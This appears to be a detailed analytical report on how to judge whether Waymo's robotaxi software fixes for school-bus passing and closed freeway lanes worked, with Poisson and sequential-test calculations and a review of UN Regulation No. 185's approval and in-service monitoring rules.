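Later figures give a fairer test of the completed update. Austin's count rose from 19 in mid-November to 25 by February 10, so at most six incidents happened after the rollout. Excluding holidays, the first period had about 60 school days and the second about 45. The rate per school day therefore fell by about 58%, with a 95% interval from 86% lower to 10% higher. If the rate had not changed, the chance of six or fewer incidents in the second period would be about 4%.

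This is moderate evidence of improvement. Growth in the fleet and closer attention would both tend to raise the later count, so the rate per encounter may have fallen more than the count did. But the improvement may not all be due to the November update, because Waymo changed the software again after the car-park test. Six incidents in 45 school days is still a lot for a fault Waymo had said was fixed.

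Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March would be much stronger evidence. At the winter rate, its cars would have received about 13 in Austin alone between April and early November, excluding the summer holiday, and the chance of receiving none would be about two in a million. This assumes that Waymo's statement is complete and that the district kept issuing citations as before. Incidents can also happen without a citation, as with the first event that Waymo attributed to the defect, on September 22.

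NHTSA's "majority" is harder to interpret without knowing when its count ends. The faulty release was widespread for about nine school weeks before November 17, and about 35 more school weeks passed before the query opened. If the count covers all 35, most incidents could have come after the update even if the weekly rate had fallen by nearly three quarters. If the incidents stopped in March, as the citations reportedly did, only about 15 of those weeks are relevant, and the weekly rate could have fallen by at most 40%. In either case, the rate per encounter could have fallen further if the fleet grew. In Austin, only about a quarter of the incidents up to February came after the update, so NHTSA's majority probably depends on other cities, later months or incidents that the district did not record.

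### The data that would settle it

Waymo probably has most of the necessary data, since its engineers noticed that the rate of illegal passes was rising. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA asked for the exact software version in every incident and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. This is close to what an analyst needs, but NHTSA asked for each car's total encounters without splitting them by version, so the answers would not give a rate for each release. They could also cover only a short period after the rollout, because Waymo had to respond by January 20.

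Counts of encounters with stopped school buses for each software version would allow a quick comparison. Suppose the faulty release illegally passed one stopped bus in 1,000. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass would show with 95% confidence that a new release's rate was below one in 10,000. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus per school day, they would reach 30,000 encounters in two weeks.

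Investigators would also need to know whether each later incident came from a return of the recalled defect, a remote assistant's mistake, or a failure to see the stop arm. Waymo could replay the recordings of the original incidents in simulation with the old and new software. If the new software still drove on in some of them, the update would have failed at its main purpose. If it stayed stopped in all of them, the later incidents would probably have other causes.

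The staged rollout allows another comparison, because updated and older cars drove at the same time of year and under the same public attention between November 5 and 17. Waymo knows which version each of the five Austin cars was running. It linked a citation on November 14 to the defect, which suggests that at least one car had not yet received the update. But even if all five had the old software, an update with no effect would produce that result about 10% of the time, so the comparison would also need incidents or near misses from Waymo's other cities.

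## Waymo and closed freeway lanes: incidents before and after a fix

Waymo's cars illegally passed another school bus within two weeks of the school-bus update. After a fix for closed freeway lanes in June 2026, the cars had no known incident in closed lanes for 14 weeks, then drove into them 11 times in less than six weeks. The 14 weeks without a known incident were much weaker evidence that the fix had worked than they seemed before October.

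### Two recalls in five months

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the incidents. On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the service recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

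Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The school-bus defect also came from a wrong priority.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

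Rivers reports that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes marked closed with cones.

The California DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the three cars' entry to November 5, but the recall documents give November 9. The DMV also cited a Waymo that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

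When the order became public on November 17, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. By then it had offered them in five areas, the original three plus Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Two days later it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It had no final remedy and kept the cars off freeways while it developed one. Waymo had responded similarly to a flooded road in April by restricting driving where floods were likely (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

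Waymo's cars were still off freeways on November 30, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### What the absence of collisions shows

Waymo says that none of these entries led to a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* for the spring and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) for the autumn. If the 24 entries were independent, a record of no collisions would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per entry at 95% confidence. They were not independent, because several cars entered the same kind of closure on the same day, so the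 risk could be even higher.

Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts the ban with Waymo's crash record. The ban can be justified even if the record is accurate, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and its crash count omits dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. The DMV acted on a leading indicator of crashes, which is reasonable when a single collision could kill several workers.

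### Why one closure can catch seven cars

Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads the cones at a closure, others arriving from the same direction will probably misread them too, whereas a second human driver may well read them correctly. The number of Waymos that enter the closure therefore depends heavily on how many pass before somebody removes the cones or routes the fleet away from the road.

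A Waymo spokesperson called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, while the DMV described "recurrent incursions". The 13 spring entries were not isolated, since they fell on three days, which had one, five and seven entries.

The Poisson model assumes independent events, so it makes a total of 13 look more precise than it is. If incident days occur at random and each brings a varying number of entries, the variance of the total exceeds the Poisson variance by a factor of

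Σs² / Σs = (1² + 5² + 7²) / (1 + 5 + 7) = 75/13 ≈ 5.8

where s is the number of entries on each day. The 13 entries therefore provide about as much information as 13/5.8, or 2.3, independent events. Counting incident days instead of entries is a simple way to allow for this.

Even incidents on different days may not be independent. April 11 was a Saturday and April 19 a Sunday, so the incidents on those days may both have involved the same programme of weekend roadworks in Phoenix. In that case, there were only two independent failures that spring, one in Phoenix and one in the Bay Area.

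### How much a quiet summer shows

June 25 to October 1 is 14 weeks. To judge whether 14 weeks without an incident is surprising, we need to know how many incidents the old software would have had in that time. The table shows how much that number and the Poisson probability of no incidents depend on what we count and when we start counting.

| What we count before the fix | Starting from | Expected in 14 weeks | Chance of none if nothing improved |
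|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incident days | First entry, 5 weeks before the May halt | 7.9 | 0.04% |
| 3 incident days | Start of public freeway service, 27 weeks before the halt | 1.6 | 21% |
| 13 separate entries | Start of public freeway service | 6.8 | 0.1% |
| 2 areas with failures | Start of public freeway service | 1.0 | 35% |

Before the fix, the cars went about 21 weeks without a known entry into a closed freeway lane, which is longer than the quiet summer that followed the fix. With those weeks counted, there was about a one-in-five chance of a quiet summer even if the fix did nothing. Counting from the first entry makes the quiet summer look decisive, but it leaves out those weeks and starts the count at a failure.

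The shorter count would be right if the fault was new in the spring, for example if a March release introduced it. Waymo's filing does not give the date the fault began. It reports that the committee considered "these and other events" in May, so there may have been earlier entries that Waymo did not list.

The percentages in the table are also calculated as if the old rate were known, although it comes from only three incident days. The conditional test used for the school buses avoids this problem. If the rate never changed, each of the three days had a 66% chance of falling in the 27 weeks before the halt rather than the 14 weeks after the return. The chance that all three did is 0.66³, or 28%. With the shorter count, the first entry defines the start of the period, so only the other two days count as evidence. The chance that both fell before the halt is then about 7.5%, far above the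 0.04% in the table.

We also don't know how much the cars drove on freeways that summer. Waymo "began to resume" on June 25, but on July 29 *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as beginning. If there was little freeway driving before July 29, the period without incidents lasted only nine weeks, and the chance of no incident days rises to 36%. If weekly freeway driving was instead twice its pre-halt level for all 14 weeks, the chance falls to about 4%.

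Part of Waymo's fix was to keep cars away from closures the company knew about. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes an absence of later incidents harder to interpret, because a car that never encounters a closure is not tested on whether it can recognise one.

Under the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, showing with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen requires a period without incidents about three times as long as the average gap between them. That gap was nine weeks, so Waymo would have needed 27 weeks without an incident, until the end of December, while driving as much on freeways each week as before. Showing that the rate had at least halved would have required about a year without an incident.

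### Why the incidents came back

A single new incident shows that a fix did not eliminate a problem, even after a long period without incidents, but it cannot show whether the fix reduced the problem. The weekly rate of incidents, a crude measure, did not improve. Over the whole period from June 25 to November 9, the cars entered closed lanes 11 times in about 20 weeks, or 0.56 times a week, compared with 0.49 before the May halt.

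The number of days with an incident would be a better measure, but Rivers gives only a range of dates for the eight incidents up to November 6. If all eight happened on one day, there were two incident days after the return, about as many as expected at the old rate. If each happened on a different day, there were nine, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

As with the school buses, the count also depends on exposure. Roughly,

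entries = M × c × p

where M is the number of freeway miles, c is the number of closures the cars meet per mile, and p is the chance that a car enters a closure it meets. The software update was meant to reduce p. If it halved p while freeway miles and closures per mile each rose by 50%, entries would still rise by about 13%.

Higher mileage is plausible because freeway trips had spread from three areas to five, and the number of vehicles in the November recall was 16% higher than in June. Roadworks may also have increased in the autumn, or moved to freeways that Waymo used more. But neither change explains the timing very well unless it was large or sudden. At the old rate, the fleet should have had about 0.6 incident days between October 1 and November 9. Even with twice the mileage and twice the closures per mile, it should have had only about 2.5.

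A partial fix could explain why reported incidents stopped and then resumed. The spring entries involved at least two situations, ramp closure signs in Phoenix and cones beside an open lane in the Bay Area. An update that handled those could still fail if, for example, the cones were further apart or a truck hid the sign. Waymo says the November recall concerns "unusual circumstances", which fits this explanation, although almost any remaining failure would look unusual once the common ones were fixed.

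The autumn incidents may instead have had a different cause. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system in construction zones, while the November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations in closed lanes. Wilkins reports that both generations were involved in the autumn incidents. A sixth-generation car may perceive a closure differently because its sensors differ. But the new system cannot explain all of the incidents, because fifth-generation cars that should have had the June remedy also entered closed lanes.

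A later release could also have undone the repair, as an update introduced the school-bus defect. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, two new releases would have come out during the quiet summer. Replaying the spring recordings on the June and October releases would test for this. If the June release stayed out of the closed lanes and the October release entered them, a later release had undone the repair.

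The filings show only that neither the June remedy nor the November 6 update stopped Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes. They do not show whether the June remedy helped, because they omit the number of closures the cars encountered and the software version in each incident.

### Returning in stages

A company that can't wait half a year for proof can return in stages, starting with a few cars or a few roads and expanding only if the results are good enough. Waymo's return to freeways seems to have been gradual, but the company has not published the stages or what the cars had to achieve before each expansion.

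A small rollout stage reduces the number of cars that can fail, but it also makes a failure harder to notice. Suppose Waymo had allowed a random tenth of its cars onto freeways in May. Of the seven cars that entered the Bay Area closures, an average of 0.7 would have been on the freeway. The chance that at least one would have been there, allowing Waymo to discover the problem, is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. For the single entry on April 11, the chance is 10%.

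The stages also have to include freeways with lane closures, because a month without an incident on freeways with no planned roadworks is weak evidence of how the cars handle closures. The number of different closures the cars have met would therefore be a much better measure of progress than weeks or miles. To show with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than 1 in 100 closures, a company needs about 300 closures without an entry. Seven cars that pass the same cones on the same night should count as one closure.

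A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will make the company expand, wait or withdraw the cars. Without one, managers can find a reason to continue after a bad week or declare success as soon as the figures look good. The rule can also require an immediate response to a single entry into a work zone, without statistics, because one entry is enough to show that other cars are at risk there. If Waymo had closed that stretch of road to its whole fleet within minutes of the first entry on May 18, some of the other six might not have happened.

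### A test that can stop early

For the slower question of whether the rate has risen, a company can use Wald's sequential test to compare a reference rate with double that rate. After n incident days, when the reference rate would have produced μ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is:

L = n ln 2 − μ

Each incident day raises L by 0.69, and driving without incidents steadily lowers it. Suppose we accept a 5% risk of a false alarm at the reference rate and a 20% risk of clearing a release with double that rate. We then raise the alarm when L reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and clear the release when L falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. The test continues while L is between those limits.

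| Incident days so far | Raise the alarm if fewer than this many were expected | Clear the release once this many were expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.56 |
| 1 | Never | 2.25 |
| 3 | Never | 3.64 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 5.02 |
| 6 | 1.39 | 5.72 |
| 8 | 2.77 | 7.10 |

Five incident days therefore raise the alarm if they occur before 0.69 were expected, and the release is cleared if there have been none by the time 1.56 were expected. Four incident days are never enough for an alarm, however quickly they occur, because 4 ln 2 is exactly the upper limit and any driving lowers L below it.

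If the analyst had started on June 25 and used the old rate of three incident days in 27 weeks as the reference, the expected number of incident days would have reached 1.56 after 97 days. The analyst would then have cleared the software on September 30, the day before the start of the period in which Waymo counted eight new incidents.

That result would have been valid but would have meant little. It favours the old rate over twice the old rate, so it suggests only that the repaired cars were no worse than the unrepaired ones. To test whether the fix had halved the rate, the analyst should use half the old rate as the reference, so that the alternative, twice the reference, is the old rate. Clearing the software would then have taken 28 weeks without an incident, until early January 2027.

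The analyst also has to start a new test after each clearance, because the software and the roads keep changing. In a test that started on October 1 and used the old rate as the reference, the expected number would have been only 0.63 by November 9. A fifth incident day by then would have raised the alarm. There was a fifth day if the eight earlier incidents fell on at least four different days.

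Clustering causes much larger errors if the analyst counts entries instead of days. The old rate was 13 entries in 27 weeks, so the expected number of entries reaches 1.56 in a little over three weeks. The analyst would have cleared the software in mid-July, before Holt reported that the cars were starting to return to freeways. If incident days had become twice as frequent, there would still be a 49% chance of none in those three weeks, so the analyst would clear a release with double the rate at least 49% of the time, instead of 20%.

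False alarms also become more common, because one bad closure can produce five or more entries in a night. If each incident day brings one, five or seven entries with equal probability, as in the spring, the analyst would raise a false alarm about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Counting incident days brings both risks back close to their intended levels, but a release with no incidents then takes 14 weeks to clear instead of three. If cars enter the same closure on several days, even 14 weeks is too short, and the analyst should count closures instead.

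## UN Regulation No. 185: approval with monitoring afterwards

Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority would approve an automated driving system (ADS) before sale, and the manufacturer would then have to collect and report data on the approved vehicles. Regulators call this in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR). By comparison, Waymo's closed-lane incidents became public through recall filings and a change to a state permit.

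### Two texts with different legal force

WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted Regulation No. 185 on June 24, 2026, together with Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two have parallel requirements but fall under different international agreements, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among governments that mostly use type approval, such as those of the EU, Japan and South Korea. A manufacturer with an approval from one participating country can sell the vehicle in the others without further approval. GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It binds manufacturers only once a government writes it into national law.

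NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement should start the process of adopting all or part of a GTR. A country that decides it can't do so sends WP.29 a written explanation. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* raises the possibility of adjusting the text to fit Canadian law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The UN Secretary-General received it on July 28 and notified governments on July 30, according to the United Nations. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months of the notification, by the end of January 2027. It would then take effect immediately, except in countries that had objected or had announced that they would not yet apply it.

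### What the manufacturer has to show

Approval rests partly on an audit of the manufacturer. UN News (2026) reported that the company needs a safety management system covering the whole life of the ADS. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures the company uses to find and deal with risks. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the guidance mention a written safety policy, staff training, and channels for passing on safety information. Sandhu and colleagues add that the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers.

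The manufacturer also submits a safety case to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, and the simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. An auditor can therefore ask why the company trusts its simulator, which matters because a simulator can overstate the performance of one release more than that of another.

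Relying on audits has the same drawback as Waymo's safety case, because a company with a sound process can still approve a bad release.

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of October 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Authorities could use their own judgement to fill these gaps, but they might fill them differently.

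### What the manufacturer reports afterwards

According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety-performance data every year. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder for automated driving.

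The table applies those categories to events like the ones in earlier sections, as if each had involved an approved ADS. The list is not exhaustive, so the detailed definitions could cover other events.

| Event | Reportable under these categories? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi injures a cyclist | Yes, as a collision |
| A car brakes hard for a danger that does not exist | Probably, as an emergency manoeuvre |
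| A car drives into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything | Yes, if its ODD excludes closed lanes |
| A car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone | Doubtful |

In the third row, whether the event is reportable can depend on how the manufacturer describes its ODD. If the description excludes closed lanes, every entry into one is a reportable departure from the ODD. If it includes roadworks, the same entry is a driving error inside the ODD and may not be reportable unless the car hits something or brakes sharply.

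Britain's list of items for the next phase of work includes a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", missing rows in the reporting templates, and undefined units and calculations. If two manufacturers count different events or use different units as a result, nobody can compare their annual figures.

Annual figures are also too slow and too coarse for comparing releases, unless the manufacturer breaks them down by release. A company that replaces its software every six weeks would put about nine releases into each annual report. If one of the nine had three times the crash rate of the others, and all drove equally far, the year's overall rate would rise by only 22%. The authority would probably read that as an ordinary bad year, and the release would have been replaced long before the report arrived. The prompt reports could reveal a large regression much earlier, but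 they can't be used to calculate a rate without the number of miles or encounters.

### What an authority can do with the reports

UN vehicle regulations normally let an authority withdraw an approval if vehicles no longer conform to it. Withdrawal is severe, and it suits a manufacturer that has broken the rules better than one whose latest release misjudges cyclists slightly more often. Regulation No. 185 also requires vehicles to support remote termination, which switches off the automated driving features until somebody with authority restores them. Once somebody has noticed that a release is dangerous, remote termination could stop it within hours.

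The intermediate steps are less clear. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to add "explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and approval review", which suggests that the adopted text leaves that link at least partly implicit. The Commission also wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Waymo's experience supports having such a plan, since its cars run the same software and seven of them drove into closed lanes on one day.

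### When an update needs a new approval

Regulation No. 185 assumes that an ADS does not change its behaviour by learning while it drives. Whatever the network learns from fleet data therefore reaches the cars as a software update, which UN Regulation No. 156 governs.

Under Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the change affects anything an authority has approved and, if so, takes the change to the authority. Driver assistance has similar arrangements, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains a section on modified vehicle types and extensions of approval. In general, the authority can accept a modification under the existing approval, extend the approval after further checks, or require a new approval.

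Extending the ODD from city streets to motorways would clearly affect the approval of the ADS, while repairing a door sensor would not. Retraining is harder to classify because it can change the car's behaviour even if the manufacturer intends no change to any approved function. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change affects the approval, so the audit of its update process matters more than any single decision by the authority.

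The working group has not settled the thresholds for system updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, "System updates and thresholds" was on a list of remaining items in May 2026, and it is still on the list for the second phase of work. The group for that phase is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and must deliver its proposals by January 2029. A company that updates its cars' software every six weeks would do so about 18 times between those dates.

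Two proposals differ widely. In October, the Netherlands presented one of them, an "AI management system" that would regulate how a company handles data, develops and checks its models, controls changes and monitors the results. One of its stated advantages is that authorities would not have to approve model updates again. Companies could then release repairs quickly, but authorities would have to rely even more on audits of the company.

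Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to deciding how to drive. Its paper notes that these systems give limited visibility into their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. It is also harder to limit the review of an update, because every test of the car's driving depends on the network that engineers retrained. If they retrain a separate pedestrian detector, they can at least list the tests that depend on it.

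How software is identified can greatly affect crash statistics. Under Regulation No. 156, manufacturers use an identification number for software relevant to an approval. As originally written, the regulation requires a new number only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. Several releases could therefore share a number, and an authority that sorted crashes by that number would combine the crashes from all of them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on software identification in September 2026. For monitoring, the most useful rule would be to require a different number for every release.

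### Whether a new release must be as safe as the last

The rules require an automated-driving system to be compared with a competent and careful human driver. Nothing in the official accounts of the rules suggests that a manufacturer must also show a new release to be at least as safe as its predecessor. The accounts also give no margin, confidence level or minimum mileage for such a comparison.

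In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told WP.29 that "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" play a smaller part in them than the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and ISMR, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A release can therefore be worse than the one before and still comply. In the invented example near the start, System B's third release would meet the standard if a competent and careful driver did no better. If a manufacturer claims in its safety case that its process does not release versions that are worse than their predecessors, an authority can ask for the evidence and hold the company to the claim. But the manufacturer chooses whether to make that claim and how much worse a release must be to contradict it.

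The guidance document that accompanies the rules will not change this. It explains the requirements and gives examples, but a draft stated that it would introduce no new obligations. WP.29 received a version dated November 13, 2026, and the working party plans for its adoption in March 2027.

One of the July proposals for the guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine and apply it, with allowance for national differences, so their benchmarks could vary widely. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco was 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the wider area was 1.27. A release with two injury crashes per million miles would look much safer than human drivers on the first figure and more dangerous on the second. Both figures describe average drivers, and the rate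 for careful drivers is even harder to establish.

Op den Camp and de Gelder suggest another reference for monitoring, the system that passed the approval assessment. They want ISMR to give an early indication when responses depart from those expected of that system, including after updates. Because the reference is fixed, the comparison would detect small losses as they add up. It would also flag improvements, so somebody would still have to decide whether each departure was for the better.

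### From a claim to an alarm

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check a safety case's claims after approval. An SPI can reveal that the whole fleet no longer behaves as the safety case assumed. A car also monitors itself, and can respond to a failing sensor during a trip. Zoox's "robot monitor", for example, assesses the health of the vehicle's hardware and software, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026).

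Here is an invented SPI for a fleet that overtakes cyclists 20,000 times a week.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car passes closer than 1.5 metres in no more than 1 in 1,000 overtakes |
| Measure | Close passes per 20,000 overtakes, counted separately for each release |
| Threshold | 29 or more in a week |
| Response | Stop installing the release, replay the recordings with the previous release, then repair the software or correct the safety case |

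If the true rate were exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, the fleet would average 20 close passes a week, and chance would produce 29 or more, enough to set off the alarm, in about 3% of weeks. Over six weeks, the chance of at least one alarm would be 19%. If the rate doubled to 2 in 1,000, the alarm would go off in about 97% of weeks. A lower threshold would catch smaller increases but cause more false alarms.

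The same SPI can miss a serious regression. Suppose the old release made 6 close passes a week and the new one averages 18. The rate has tripled but is still within the claim, and the alarm would go off in only about 1% of weeks. Comparing the two releases directly would reveal the change quickly. Suppose the new release made 18 close passes in its first week, against 6 for the old one over the same number of overtakes. Two equally good releases would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the new one only about 1% of the time. A company that wants to know both whether a release is safe enough and whether it is worse than the last one needs a separate threshold for each question.

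Choosing what to measure is harder than doing the arithmetic. In October, the European Commission presented research that tested how well possible safety performance indicators (SPIs) separated crashes from normal driving. It used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) scored 0.883 and time-to-collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that headway would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time.

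That result separates the two groups well, but it doesn't make headway a reliable alarm. Suppose a threshold caught 80% of crashes and also flagged 20% of normal driving, which is roughly what a score of 0.88 allows. If 1 in 10,000 stretches of driving ended in a crash, only about 1 in 2,500 flagged stretches would end in one. The number of flags would mostly reflect how closely the car normally follows other traffic. The research also used human drivers, whose short gaps may come from impatience or inattention, while an ADS may follow closely because its engineers judged this safe given its faster reactions.

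### Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU already combines approval with monitoring for fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, Regulation 2022/1426 requires a safety management system and specifies which in-use data manufacturers report to approval authorities. The Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon.

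Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar comparison, with "careful and competent human drivers". Its safety principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The Act requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish reports. These reports would be useful to outsiders, although they need not give separate results for each software release.

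The United States supported the GTR in WP.29 but has not adopted it into federal law. In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards, and how it might affect innovation. In July, the agency instead began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and it will take comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks, and continuous monitoring after deployment. Companies could ignore voluntary guidance, so for now federal oversight of a new release depends on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Regulation No. 185 will not apply to Waymo's American fleet, even if it takes effect in January.

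### Flexible rules or numerical limits

Regulation No. 185 covers everything from small four-wheeled vehicles to buses and lorries, in any ODD for which a manufacturer seeks approval. A single limit on crashes would be too lenient for a shuttle on a quiet campus or too strict for a taxi in a crowded city. The law firm Sidley describes the safety case as the alternative to a "single, bright-line performance metric" (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators welcomed the draft's performance-based approach in its comments to NHTSA (AAMVA, 2026). Flexible rules can also still apply when technology changes, and the group working on the second phase must keep its proposals technology-neutral.

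A fixed pass mark also gives companies a reason to improve the number without making the system safer. California's disengagement reports had no pass mark, but companies could still improve their figures by choosing easier roads or classifying takeovers differently. They would be much more tempted to do so if approval depended on the figures.

The first argument for numerical limits is that, under mutual recognition, countries may have to admit vehicles that another country's authority approved on weak evidence. Without a common limit, a manufacturer could look for the most lenient authority, and an authority that wanted to refuse approval would have little to cite in support. The guidance document and a new series of workshops are meant to make decisions more uniform, but they do not replace a limit. In January 2026, China's representative told WP.29's working party on automated vehicles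 that more work was necessary and that China's own regulation would build on the GTR with additional and more detailed provisions.

Numerical reference values also make it harder for a company to change its target after a disappointing result. If the company writes into its safety case that a small increase in near misses is acceptable, an auditor without a reference value may find it hard to disagree.

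Whether a limit is practical depends on the type of event it covers and the size of the fleet. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out at about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If a rule required a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that each release's rate was below this, the release would have to drive 14 million miles without such a crash, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo could do that in three and a half weeks. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need almost three years.

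Passing would also be weak evidence that a release had not regressed. Waymo's overall rate is about 0.011 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A release with ten times that rate would have a 21% chance of driving the 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The limit would keep out releases more dangerous than human drivers, at least in large fleets, but a release far worse than its predecessor could easily pass.

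Limits make more sense for frequent events, where a few weeks of driving can show whether a limit has been met. Regulators could set them separately for different kinds of vehicle and road. For rarer harm, the rules could instead specify a procedure. Before each release, a manufacturer would state which comparison it will make and how large a loss it will tolerate, and it would then report events and exposure for that release. The manufacturer could choose its own methods but would have to do so before seeing the results.

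The Commission's October proposals are a partial solution. They include leading safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurable definitions of reportable events and longer reporting templates. If the new templates required mileage for each release, authorities could calculate event rates by release, which outsiders cannot do for Waymo today.
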